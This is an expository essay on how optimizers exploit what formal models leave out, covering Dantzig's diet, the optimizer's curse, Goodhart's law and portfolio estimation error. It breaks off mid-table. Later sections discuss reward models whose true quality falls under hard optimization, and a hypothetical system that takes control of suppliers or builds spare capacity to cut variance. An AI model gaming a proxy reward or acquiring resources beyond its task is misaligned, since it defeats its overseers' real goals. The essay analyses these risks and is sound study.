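# How optimal solutions exploit what a formal model leaves out

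## What a formal optimization problem contains and what it leaves out

Mathematical optimization means expressing a decision as a formula to maximize or minimize, listing the limits a choice must respect, and computing the best choice within those limits. Companies and governments use it to route vehicles, build investment portfolios and allocate budgets, and engineers use similar methods to train machine learning models. Operations research, which applies these methods to running organizations, grew out of military planning around the Second World War.

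No formal model can include everything. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives the example of a bus, which a transit planner may reduce to a capacity, a route and a fuel level. Most omissions of this sort are harmless, and every usable model needs some. Others cause trouble because a search for the highest score will select the highest-scoring solution even if it scores well only because the formula is missing something.

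### Dantzig's diet

George Dantzig (1914–2005) was the American mathematician who developed the simplex method in 1947, the first practical way to compute such best choices for large plans. In the early 1950s, after he moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, his doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to use a computer to choose his meals. He told the story in a 1990 essay, *The Diet Problem*, which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes at length.

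Dantzig punched data on more than 500 foods into cards for RAND's IBM 701. He kept the nutritional requirements of an earlier model and limited himself to 1,500 calories a day. He disliked the hunger of dieting, so he had the computer maximize fullness rather than minimize cost. After some thought, he measured fullness as the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it.

The first solution was a slightly odd supper plus 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so every gallon counted in full as filling food. He decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it. The next run gave 200 bouillon cubes a day. He stirred four into a cup of hot water at breakfast, spat it out, and called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements had no limit on salt. The doctor said they didn't need one because most people had the sense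 not to eat too much. Dantzig limited the cubes to three a day, and he credits this as the origin of upper bounds on variables in his field.

The next menu included two pounds of bran. He limited the bran, and the following menu was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead. His wife Anne, who was supposed to cook all this, then took over. She kept the ideas she liked from the menus and put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

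The numbers may be wrong. Dantzig gave Lustig smaller ones in *George Dantzig*, an interview on the website of the professional society INFORMS, where he recalled a couple of gallons of vinegar and a limit of two cubes. A textbook passage, *Optimized Diet*, has several liters of vinegar and says only that the truth of the story is "not entirely out of the question". Five hundred gallons within 1,500 calories would also mean three calories a gallon, but real vinegar has hundreds. Either the data had the calories wrong as well, or the figure grew as the story was retold over forty years. The causes Dantzig gives for each result make sense with either the larger or the smaller numbers.

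### The parts of the problem

The quantities of the 500 foods were Dantzig's *decision variables*, the numbers the computation could set. The *objective* is the formula to maximize or minimize, here total dry weight. A *constraint* is a condition that a solution must satisfy, such as the calorie limit. The *feasible set* contains every solution that satisfies all the constraints. A *solver* is any procedure that searches the feasible set for the best solution, whether a few hundred lines of code or an AI system.

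Dantzig's problem was a *linear program*, meaning that its constraints were linear inequalities and its objective was a linear formula. Each food contributes in proportion to its quantity, and the contributions add up. This is already a strong assumption about a diet, because it makes the two-hundredth bouillon cube count exactly as much as the first.

*Optimized Diet* has an example small enough to check by hand. A snack bar must add vitamin A, vitamin C and fiber to each dish, using carrots ($c$ kilograms), cabbage ($k$) and some pickled cucumbers from the cellar ($p$), as cheaply as possible in euros:

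$$\text{minimize}\quad 0.75c + 0.5k + 0.15p$$

$$\text{vitamin A:}\quad 35c + 0.5k + 0.5p \ge 0.5$$

$$\text{vitamin C:}\quad 60c + 300k + 10p \ge 15$$

$$\text{fiber:}\quad 30c + 20k + 10p \ge 4$$

with no quantity below zero. The optimum costs 7 cents: 9.5 grams of carrot, 38 of cabbage and 290 of pickled cucumber. Put those amounts back into the three requirements and each comes out met with nothing to spare, apart from rounding. A constraint that the solution uses up exactly is *binding*. Nobody wants 290 grams of pickled cucumber with a hot dog, so the textbook suggests a maximum. A cap of 100 grams would raise the lowest possible cost to 9 cents, and the cap would itself be binding.

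Something similar happens in the NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, where milk and bread are both at their upper limit of ten servings, while corn, at 1.94, is between its limits. When someone adds a limit to prevent an absurd answer, the new answer is often exactly at that limit. The person who chose ten servings, or three bouillon cubes, has then decided how much of that food is on the menu.

Using a single objective was new. Dantzig told Lustig that wartime planners at the Pentagon had worked with hundreds of subjective ground rules, some of which amounted to asking the general which plan he preferred. He counted replacing them with one objective function among his main contributions. The change made the computation possible, but it also meant that the general's knowledge no longer affected the plan unless someone had put it into the formula.

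### What Stigler knew he was leaving out

An *omitted quantity* affects how good a solution really is but appears in neither the objective nor the constraints. Dantzig's first diet calculations built on the work of the economist George Stigler, who left several such quantities out on purpose. In 1945 Stigler looked for the cheapest year's diet that would meet nine nutritional requirements, choosing among 77 foods. His diet consisted of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans, and cost $39.93 at 1939 prices. Two years later, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 man-days testing the simplex method on his data and, according to *History of the Diet Problem*, brought the cost down to $39.69.

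Low-cost diets designed by professional dieticians cost two or three times as much as Stigler's. He attributed the difference to palatability, variety and the prestige of certain foods, and wrote of his own menus that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". Whether an omission matters depends on how the answer will be used as well as on the model. Stigler was right to leave these factors out because he wanted a separate figure for the price of bare nutrition, but the same omissions were wrong for Dantzig, who planned to eat the result.

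### Model value, true value and model error

Write $V(x)$ for the *model value* of a solution $x$, the score that the formal problem gives it, and $U(x)$ for its *true value*, its worth to the people whose goal it was. (Where the objective is a cost, take $V$ as minus the cost.) The *model error* is the difference

$$e(x) = V(x) - U(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V(x) = U(x) + e(x).$$

A solver that maximizes $V$ therefore maximizes the true value plus the error, and nothing in the procedure separates the two. A gallon of vinegar weighs a little over 8 pounds and is about 95 percent water. Dantzig's objective counted it as 8 pounds of filling food, but by his own measure the correct figure was under half a pound. Each added gallon brought nearly 8 more pounds of error, which raised the objective more than any real food did.

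A short derivation shows how much damage this can do. Let $x^*$ be the solution with the highest model value and $y$ the feasible solution with the highest true value. Since $x^*$ won, $V(x^*) \ge V(y)$. Substituting $U + e$ on both sides and rearranging gives

$$U(y) - U(x^*) \le e(x^*) - e(y).$$

The left side is the true value lost by trusting the model, and it cannot exceed the difference between the two errors. A model that is wrong by the same amount everywhere does no harm, however large the amount, because it still ranks every solution correctly. The harm comes from error that varies between solutions. Even random error matters, because picking the top score favors candidates whose errors raise their scores.

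The subtraction requires $U$ and $V$ to be on the same scale, which is difficult because nobody has a formula for a diet's worth in pounds of fullness. In practice, people usually learn about $U$ by judging particular solutions, as Anne Dantzig did.

### Wrong data, missing constraints, wrong objectives

Three different mistakes produced Dantzig's menus. The vinegar came from wrong data: the formula was as he intended, but a number in it was false. The bouillon came from a missing constraint, since every figure for the cubes may have been accurate and the problem still had no limit on salt. Bran and molasses point to a wrong objective. Dry weight is a stand-in for fullness, and two pounds of molasses has plenty of one without being a satisfying day's food. (Bran is arguable. A limit on fiber would have stopped it, though not the molasses.)

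Laufer and colleagues group these errors a little differently. They list mismeasurement as one problem, but put both missing constraints and wrong objectives under "misspecified values", where a model omits something that matters or puts it in the wrong place. Separating all three helps with repair because each needs a different fix. Correct data would have fixed the vinegar, a limit on sodium would have dealt with bouillon and every other salty food at once, and only a better measure of fullness would have helped with the molasses. Dantzig instead removed or capped one food at a time. That was easy on the computer, but it left the cause in place, so molasses followed bran a day later because it had a similar profile.

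The doctor's remark explains why the requirements had no salt limit. Food tastes terrible long before it contains a dangerous amount of salt, so people who choose their own food don't need a written limit. The requirements could omit one and still be right for everyone they were meant for. But when a solver chose the food instead, taste played no part in the choice, and nothing else limited the salt. Constraints of this kind are hard to list in advance because ordinary behavior never comes near them, so nobody has a reason to write them down.

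Other gaps have more ordinary causes, and *Optimization in Software Engineering* (2019) cites a list by Meignan and colleagues that includes goals that are hard to quantify, simplifications that keep the computation manageable, and problems that nobody has yet defined well. Some omissions are fairly safe. Stigler's 77 foods included almost no fresh fruit, nuts or fresh fish, and he expected that a fuller list would lower the cost, possibly by a lot. The omission rules out better diets, but a solver cannot choose too much of a food that isn't on the list.

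Some flawed solutions are harder to spot than a diet full of vinegar. Laufer and colleagues describe a delivery company that assumes each truck has a fixed fuel efficiency, ignoring speed and traffic lights. The resulting routes could be worse than the old ones, but they would look normal on a map.

### Optimization strength and fidelity

*Optimization strength* is how far a search moves from an ordinary solution towards the highest model value. One measure is the number of candidates the search compares. Another is the fraction of the gap in model value between an ordinary solution and the optimum that the search closes. Computer scientists also use a guarantee called the approximation factor, α. Laufer and colleagues define an α-approximation algorithm as one that always returns a solution whose value is within a factor α of the best, so a factor of 1 means an exact optimum.

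These measures can disagree widely, so calling one search stronger than another means little unless the measure is clear. According to a passage that Dantzig quoted to Lustig from his own book, Stigler tried only a "handful" of 510 possible combinations of his selected foods. By that count, his search was weak. Yet his diet cost just 0.6 percent more than the minimum, and if the dieticians' diets are the ordinary solution, he had covered more than 99 percent of the distance to the minimum. The clerks took 120 man-days to find the last 24 cents of savings.

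*Fidelity* is how well model value tracks true value over the solutions that the solver can reach. If people can judge a sample of solutions, they can check whether the model ranks the sample in the same order as they do. They can also estimate the spread of the model error (its largest value minus its smallest), which limits the possible loss, as the inequality above shows. Or they can try the chosen solution and compare the result with the model's prediction. Dantzig's cup of brine was a simple test of this kind.

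Fidelity has to be judged over the solutions that the solver can reach. Dry weight might rank a hundred ordinary dinners fairly well by how filling they are, but none of those dinners contains 200 bouillon cubes. A fidelity score measured on ordinary solutions justifies relying on the model only when the search stays among such solutions, and a stronger search may go beyond them.

### Ackoff's objection

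Operations researchers have long known that a model's optimum differs from the real problem's optimum. In *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, Ackoff and Sasieni (1968) reasoned that because no model describes its problem exactly, the best solution in the model is never the best solution in reality. They still expected a good model's optimum to come close, and in any case to be considerably better than the practice it was meant to replace.

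That last claim is too strong, and the same algebra shows when it fails. Let $z$ be the existing practice. Then

$$U(x^*) - U(z) = [V(x^*) - V(z)] - [e(x^*) - e(z)].$$

The new plan is better than the old one only if its gain in model value is larger than its increase in error. This may well be true for a problem like Stigler's, which has decent price data and a narrow question, but it wasn't true for the vinegar in the diet Dantzig's model produced.

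By 1979 Russell Ackoff, one of the field's pioneers, had become much harsher. In *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979), he attacked the discipline's whole concept of optimization. He argued that managers face tangles of changing problems that affect one another, which he called messes, and that an analyst gets a solvable problem only by extracting it from a mess. The quotation site WIST gives his line as "Managers do not solve problems, they manage messes". On this view, the solution is optimal for the extracted problem, but what the analyst left out still matters. Kruger (2015), in *The ontology of Operations Research and Complexity Theory*, illustrates the point with a company that sites its warehouses at the lowest cost and puts local storage and transport firms out of work. This can happen even when the model is right about every cost it contains.

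Ackoff was too pessimistic when he predicted a bleak future for mathematical operations research. Pidd (2001), in *The futures of OR*, agreed that solving a model may not solve an organization's problem for long, but pointed to the large optimization models behind dynamic pricing as evidence that the mathematics still had a strategic role. When Lustig asked Dantzig for the most invalid criticism of optimization, Dantzig named the idea that it is a waste of time because nobody knows the exact input data. In the same interview, he acknowledged that the models assume precise knowledge that planners don't have, and said that everyone should be working on planning under uncertainty, with plans that hedge.

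## Choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates

An analyst can estimate every option without bias and still overestimate the one that ranks highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about decision analysts, who rank projects by estimated value and recommend the highest, but the argument applies to any solver that does the same.

### The optimizer's curse

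Fair here means *unbiased*, so if the analyst estimated one option many times, with fresh errors each time, the errors would average zero. As before, let $x^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $y$ the option that is truly best. The loss from trusting the estimates, $U(y) - U(x^*)$, is at most $e(x^*) - e(y)$. Since no option is better than $y$, the loss can't be negative, so $e(x^*) \ge e(y)$.

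The truly best option, $y$, doesn't depend on the estimates, so the error in its estimate averages zero. The winner's error is never smaller than $y$'s, so it averages zero or more, and it averages more than zero whenever another option has a chance of outscoring $y$. Ben-Haim (2019) gives essentially this proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

To see how large the effect is, take three options that are all worth exactly zero, and give each estimate an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The winning estimate is the largest of three random draws, which averages 0.85. All of that is disappointment, since the option is worth nothing. With $n$ options, the largest estimate is below $v$ only if all $n$ of them are, which has probability $F(v)^n$, where $F$ is the normal distribution function and $f$ its density. The average of the largest is therefore

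$$m_n = \int v \, n F(v)^{n-1} f(v)\, dv.$$

This comes to 1.54 for 10 options, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It keeps growing as options are added, but slowly, reaching about 4.9 for a million.

Overestimates can add up when a solver makes many small choices. Choosing between two equal options gives an average disappointment of 0.56 standard deviations of a single estimate, so if a plan's value is the sum of 100 such choices, its estimate will be about 56 of those standard deviations too high. Averaging doesn't remove the bias. Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, describes a decision tree in which chance first determines the situation, and someone then picks the better-looking of two options. Averaging the winning estimates over all the situations overvalues the tree, because the winning estimate in each situation already tends to be too high.

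### Unequal options and shared errors

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler also tried three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The disappointment figures they first published for this case were wrong. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces them, but Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old ones.

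| Separation $\Delta$ | Chance of picking the best | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The correction attributes the old numbers to an error in the simulation but doesn't describe the error. The old numbers match what you get by comparing the winning estimate with the true value of the *best* option instead of the *chosen* one, which leaves out the value lost when the chosen option isn't the best. At a separation of 1, the winning estimate averages 1.22, the best option is worth 1, and the chosen option is worth 0.68 on average.

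So the analyst expects 1.22 and gets 0.68, but picking at random would have given zero. Gelman likewise says of his decision tree that the curse is an overoptimistic valuation, and that the choices themselves may be sensible.

Choosing the highest estimate causes less overestimation when all the options share the same errors. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the chosen option is overestimated by half the fixed amount on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the average overestimate is zero. For example, several plans for developing one oil field might all use the same guess about how much oil is there. A bad guess would then change every plan's estimated value without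 favoring any of them by much.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what was known before the analysis, using Bayes' rule. They call it "disciplined skepticism". Suppose that the true values of the options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each estimate adds an independent normal error with variance $s^2$. Then $V$ has variance $1+s^2$, and its covariance with $U$ is 1. For normal quantities, the average of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so

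$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid V] = \frac{V}{1+s^2}.$$

If the errors vary as much as the true values ($s=1$), an option estimated at 3 is worth 1.5 on average. Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage* because it pulls every estimate towards the group's average.

Shrinking the estimates works because the chooser can see only the scores. A shrunken estimate is right on average over all the options that received a given score, whereas an unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated estimates of one option.

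Shrinkage changes the forecast but not the ranking when every estimate is equally noisy. If some estimates are noisier than others, it can also change which option is chosen. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* offered readers a choice of ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with a count. One box was labeled 50, and that count was exact. For the other nine, the commenter had added the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die to the true count, which gave labels of 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine boxes held 45 coins, so anyone who took the box marked 60 would have received five fewer coins than from the box marked 50.

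The labels contain enough information to avoid this. Their variance is about 72, and the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, so nearly all the variation among the nine labels is probably noise. Shrinking the 60 accordingly towards the labels' average of 48.6 gives a little over 49, which is still too high but is below 50.

Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian method requires someone to supply the probability distributions. When there are many similar options, as with the boxes, their spread helps with this. For a single unusual project, there may be little evidence on which to base a prior, and a bad prior can introduce errors of its own.

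### More searching still finds better options

In the same normal model, the highest of $n$ estimates averages $m_n\sqrt{1+s^2}$, which grows as the search gets stronger. Dividing by $1+s^2$ gives the average true value of the chosen option, $m_n/\sqrt{1+s^2}$.

| Options compared | Estimate, $s=1$ | True value, $s=1$ | Estimate, $s=2$ | True value, $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.89 | 0.38 |
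| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.44 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

With $s=2$, an analyst who picks the highest estimate among 1,000 options expects 7.25 and gets 1.45. The forecast is five times too high, but the true value is still more than twice what the best-looking of 10 options would have delivered. Adding candidates increases both the disappointment and the true value, on average. Ordinary noise of this kind is a reason to distrust the winning score and to ask whether a longer search is worth the effort, but it doesn't make the search harmful unless something else in the model changes.

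### When extreme scores are mostly error

Large errors may be more common than a normal distribution allows. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. When two independent normal quantities have an unusually large sum, both have usually contributed. If one quantity instead has a much heavier tail than the other, an unusually large sum almost certainly came from an extreme value of that quantity.

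Suppose, for example, that options are worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the chance of the model's error exceeding $x$ is $1/x^2$ (for $x$ of at least 1). Among options with a model value above 2, the average true value is 0.80, compared with 0.5 for a random pick. Above 3, the average drops to 0.69. Only about one option in 90 has a model value above 10, and the average among those is 0.55. About one in 9,900 has a model value above 100, and the average there is 0.505. Raising the threshold from 2 to 100 therefore removes nearly all of the gain over a random pick. With standard normal errors instead, the average would keep rising towards 1 as the threshold rose.

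Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. (They swap the letters $U$ and $V$.) They model optimization as a random choice among all options whose model value is above a threshold $t$, and let $t$ grow without limit. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the chosen option approaches the average over all options. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, as a normal error does, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the chosen option rises without limit.

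Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which further optimization of the measure doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. When the chosen option's true value falls back to the average, this is the weak form, because the extra searching achieves nothing but the result is no worse than a random pick.

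Harm becomes possible when error depends on true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and work through two cases. In one, true value and error are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. As the threshold $t$ grows,

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid V > t] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, t,$$

which for $a=1$, $b=s^2$ and $c=0$ is the shrinkage factor again. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that true value keeps rising whatever the covariance. They call this case benign, even though the correlation between model value and true value *among the selected options* falls to zero. Anyone who compared only the finalists would find the model nearly useless for ranking them, although the finalists are good as a group.

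This conclusion depends on their assumption that true value varies more than error does ($a > b$), which keeps $a+c$ positive. If instead $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, errors are large and tend to be higher for worse options. The coefficient is then $-0.25$, so true value falls by a quarter of a point on average for each extra point of model value. Choosing the highest estimate can therefore do harm even without heavy tails if the model systematically overrates bad options.

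In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, true value has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error has a heavy tail and is largest where true value is smallest. As model value rises, average true value falls towards zero, its minimum, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law. For one choice of their parameters ($b=3$, $\eta=1$), options with a model value above 20 have an average true value of about 0.0025. Oddly, true value falls faster in this setup when the error has a lighter tail. This is one constructed example, so we can't infer much from it about how often real errors behave like this.

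Kwa and colleagues give their own counterexample, in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. True values are standard normal, and only options worth between $-1$ and 1 have any error, with a variance of 4. A very high model value then almost always belongs to a mediocre option with a large positive error. As the model value rises, the expected true value approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because selection still favors the best of the mediocre options. Their conclusion still holds: true value levels off, whereas it would rise without limit if the light-tailed error were independent of true value.

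Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. The scores looked roughly normal in most of their tests, including one on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and one test on random text was ambiguous. Yet Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimizing hard against reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality aren't independent. If so, measuring the tail of a reward model's scores isn't enough to show that optimizing against it is safe.

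### Portfolios that magnify estimation error

Investors have long faced this problem with real data. In 1952 Harry Markowitz proposed choosing a portfolio by trading off its average return against its variance. The method, *mean-variance optimization*, needs an expected return for every asset and a covariance for every pair, which investors usually estimate from past returns. Michaud (1989) wrote in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that the method's major problem is that it tends to maximize the effects of errors in these inputs. The optimizer puts too much money into assets whose estimated returns are too high or whose estimated risks are too low. He warned that, without constraints, the result can be worse than splitting the money equally.

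DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal give an extreme example in *1/N* (2006), an early draft of their best-known paper. Two assets both return 8 percent a year on average, with a volatility (standard deviation) of 20 percent and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half in each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 percent, the weights on the two assets are proportional to $9 - 0.99 \times 8 = 1.08$ and $8 - 0.99 \times 9 = -0.91$. Scaled to add up to 1, they become 635 percent and −535 percent, so the investor borrows and sells an amount of the second asset worth over five times the fund to buy more of the first. The model predicts a return of 14.4 percent, but the actual average is still 8 percent and volatility rises from 20 to 26 percent.

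This is a real loss and not just disappointment, which seems to contradict the earlier result about ordinary noise. The difference is that a portfolio's error grows with the size of its positions. Suppose an investor puts an amount $w$ into one risky asset with average excess return $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and values the position at $\mu w - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sigma^2 w^2$, where $\gamma$ measures dislike of risk. The investor knows only an estimate of $\mu$, with an unbiased error of variance $\tau^2$. Choosing the $w$ that looks best gives, on average,

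$$\text{model value } \frac{\mu^2+\tau^2}{2\gamma\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{true value } \frac{\mu^2-\tau^2}{2\gamma\sigma^2}.$$

Estimation error raises the predicted value and lowers the true value by the same amount. If $\tau$ is larger than $\mu$, the investor would do better not to invest. Shrinking the estimate before choosing $w$ would help, because it reduces the position as well as the forecast.

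The example with two near-identical assets exaggerates how fragile the weights are. With a correlation of 0.5, the same mistake would give weights of 59 and 41 percent, which are not extreme. This dependence on correlation may partly explain why practitioners disagree so sharply about fragility. A book chapter called *Error Maximization* accepts that optimizers favor overestimated assets, but calls it a fallacy that optimized portfolios are hypersensitive to input errors. Kritzman had already dismissed the phrase "error maximization" as hype in 2006, and Michaud (2019), in *Comment on "Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?"*, objected that Kritzman's paper consisted of two examples.

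### Optimized portfolios against equal weights

In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) used seven sets of monthly returns to compare 14 portfolio models, including several designed to cope with estimation error, with the *1/N rule*, which puts an equal share into each of N assets. None of the models was consistently better than the 1/N rule on the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation), the certainty-equivalent return (the riskless return an investor would value as much as the portfolio's risky return) or the amount of trading.

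Using figures typical of the US stock market, they also calculated that plain mean-variance optimization would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to overtake equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

These numbers are easy to misread as a general law. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derive a condition that shows where they come from. Let $S$ be the best possible monthly Sharpe ratio and $\delta$ the fraction of it that equal weights achieve. With $N$ assets and $T$ months of data, both large, the optimized portfolio wins roughly when

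$$\frac{N}{T} < \frac{1-\delta^2}{1+\delta^2/S^2}.$$

Yuan and Zhou set $S$ at 0.144, close to the figure for the S&P 500, and $\delta$ at 85 percent. The optimizer then needs 3,205 months of data (about 267 years) for 25 assets and 6,410 months for 50, because equal weights already perform so well that optimizing can add little. With $S$ at 0.5 and $\delta$ at 40 percent, the same formula gives about 49 months.

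Defenders of optimization mostly attribute its poor results against equal-weight (1/N) portfolios to bad inputs. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, argue that equal weights looked better only because researchers estimated expected returns from short rolling samples, which often gave implausible numbers. They report that optimized portfolios usually outperform equal weights even with simple inputs from longer samples. Kritzman and colleagues repeated the defense in 2025. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, find that investors with modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimizing. According to *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025), Kirby and Ostdiek (2012) criticized the research design. When they set the optimizer's target return equal to that of the 1/N portfolio,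 which rules out the most aggressive positions, the optimizer outperformed 1/N on most of the same datasets.

These replies are persuasive about what a careful investor can do, but the original finding still holds. An investor who supplies better forecasts or a moderate target is correcting for the error before the optimizer can exploit it.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test with data up to 2023. Again no strategy beat equal weights everywhere. But the number of cases in which one had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio went up from 5 to 19, which they attribute to more volatile markets. Their monthly Sharpe ratios for plain mean-variance optimization are worth seeing in full:

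| Data (number of assets) | Optimized in hindsight | Optimized on the last 120 months | Optimized on all earlier months | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P sectors (11) | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| US industries (11) | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Country indexes (9) | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Market and two factor portfolios (3) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Size and value portfolios (21) | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
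| The same with more factors (24) | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The hindsight column uses the same returns to choose the portfolio and to score it, and in every row it is higher than what an investor could have earned at the time. Part of the gap comes from trading costs, which only the other columns include, rather than from the optimizer's curse. (The 120-month industry portfolio traded an average of 154 times its own value each month, a sign of unstable estimates.) Optimization beat equal weights in two of the six rows with 120 months of data, and in four with all the earlier data. Its widest margin was in the bottom row, where equal weights also fell furthest short of the hindsight figure, as Yuan and Zhou's condition would suggest.

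Yuan and Zhou find that mixing equal weights with an optimized portfolio beats equal weights alone when there are few assets relative to the data. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a similar mixture to combine forecasts of US stock returns from 13 predictors. Equal weights are exactly optimal there if every row of the covariance matrix of forecast errors has the same sum, so that no predictor adds more risk to an equally weighted combination than any other. For forecasts one month ahead, the mixture chosen from the data was almost entirely equal weights, and it did better than either method alone. At horizons of one and two years, versions of the optimized weights did best.

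## Why omitted quantities are pushed to extremes

Leaving a quantity out of a model causes more systematic errors than the chance errors behind the optimizer's curse, because the solver can use up any amount of that quantity without lowering its score.

### Omitted quantities have a price of zero

The *shadow price* of a constraint is how much loosening it by one unit improves the best objective value. In the snack bar example, the shadow price of fiber is 1.4 cents a gram, so requiring 5 grams instead of 4 would raise the cost of a dish from about 7 cents to 8.4.

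Every linear program has shadow prices. *Linear Programming Notes VI* explains that linear programs come in pairs built from the same data, and that solving the second gives the shadow prices of the first. At the optimum, each food in use supplies nutrients worth, at these prices, exactly what it costs. For example, a kilogram of pickles costs 15 cents and supplies 13.9 cents' worth of fiber and 1.1 cents' worth of vitamins.

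A constraint with room to spare has a shadow price of zero, since loosening it further changes nothing. A quantity missing from the model also effectively has a price of zero, however much people care about it. Pickles are salty, but the snack bar's problem doesn't include salt, so the salt adds nothing to their cost. If a menu with far more salt is cheaper by a hundredth of a cent, the solver will choose it.

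Putting a small price on the salt might not help. Suppose the snack bar adds a charge for salt to the price of pickles. If the total stays below 25 cents a kilogram, the cheapest solution still includes the same 290 grams of pickles. Above 25 cents, it includes none, because carrots and cabbage then both supply fiber more cheaply, at 2.5 cents a gram.

### Corner solutions

Linear programs jump like this because their best solutions are at corners of the feasible set. If a diet problem has nine nutritional requirements and no limits on individual foods, there is always a cheapest diet with at most nine foods. If a diet has ten foods, you can adjust their quantities together without changing any of the nine nutrient totals, because there are more quantities than totals. Cost is linear, so either this adjustment or its reverse doesn't raise the cost, and you can continue in that direction until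 one food reaches zero.

A linear diet model therefore tends to choose large amounts of a few foods. Stigler's problem can be solved optimally with at most nine of his 77 foods. If each food also has an upper limit, then by the same argument at most nine foods need to be strictly between their limits, while the rest are at zero or at their maximum. This is why a solution could include foods that Dantzig capped at exactly the capped amount.

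A curved objective can keep the optimal solution away from corners. If each extra serving of a food adds less value than the one before, the best menu may be a mixture. But an omitted quantity has no effect on the objective at any level, so the curvature doesn't limit how much of it the solution uses up.

### Russell's remark

In *Of myths and moonshine*, written for a discussion on Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered a system that optimizes a function of $n$ variables when its objective depends on only $k$ of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable, which Russell compared to King Midas getting exactly what he asked for.

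The word "often" is necessary because leaving a quantity out of the objective only removes the penalty for using it. The solver favors using it only if doing so also improves the objective.

That suggests asking for a moderate amount of the measured quantity instead of the maximum. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a system that should keep widget production $v$ at 15 and scores $-(v-15)^2$. If production varies randomly, the average score is

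$$-\operatorname{Var}(v) - (\mathbb{E}[v]-15)^2.$$

Hitting 15 on average eliminates the second term, but the system can still raise its score by reducing the variance, for example by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. Each further reduction raises the score by less, but if the model doesn't penalize using the resources required, even a tiny gain is enough to justify using more of them.

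Another post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, objects that extreme values are likely only if the environment is perfectly known. Uncertainty can make an extreme plan less attractive when the plan puts the measured quantity at risk. But it doesn't add the omitted quantity to the objective, so pushing that quantity to an extreme still carries no penalty.

### Two goods and one budget

Suppose that two goods, $x$ and $y$, share a budget of 1, so $x + y \le 1$. The true value is $\log x + \log y$, using natural logarithms, but the model counts only $x$. At the start there are 0.3 units of each, and 0.4 of the budget is unused. (The last column replaces the logarithms with square roots, which will matter later.)

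| $x$ | $y$ | True value, $\log x + \log y$ | With square roots, $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
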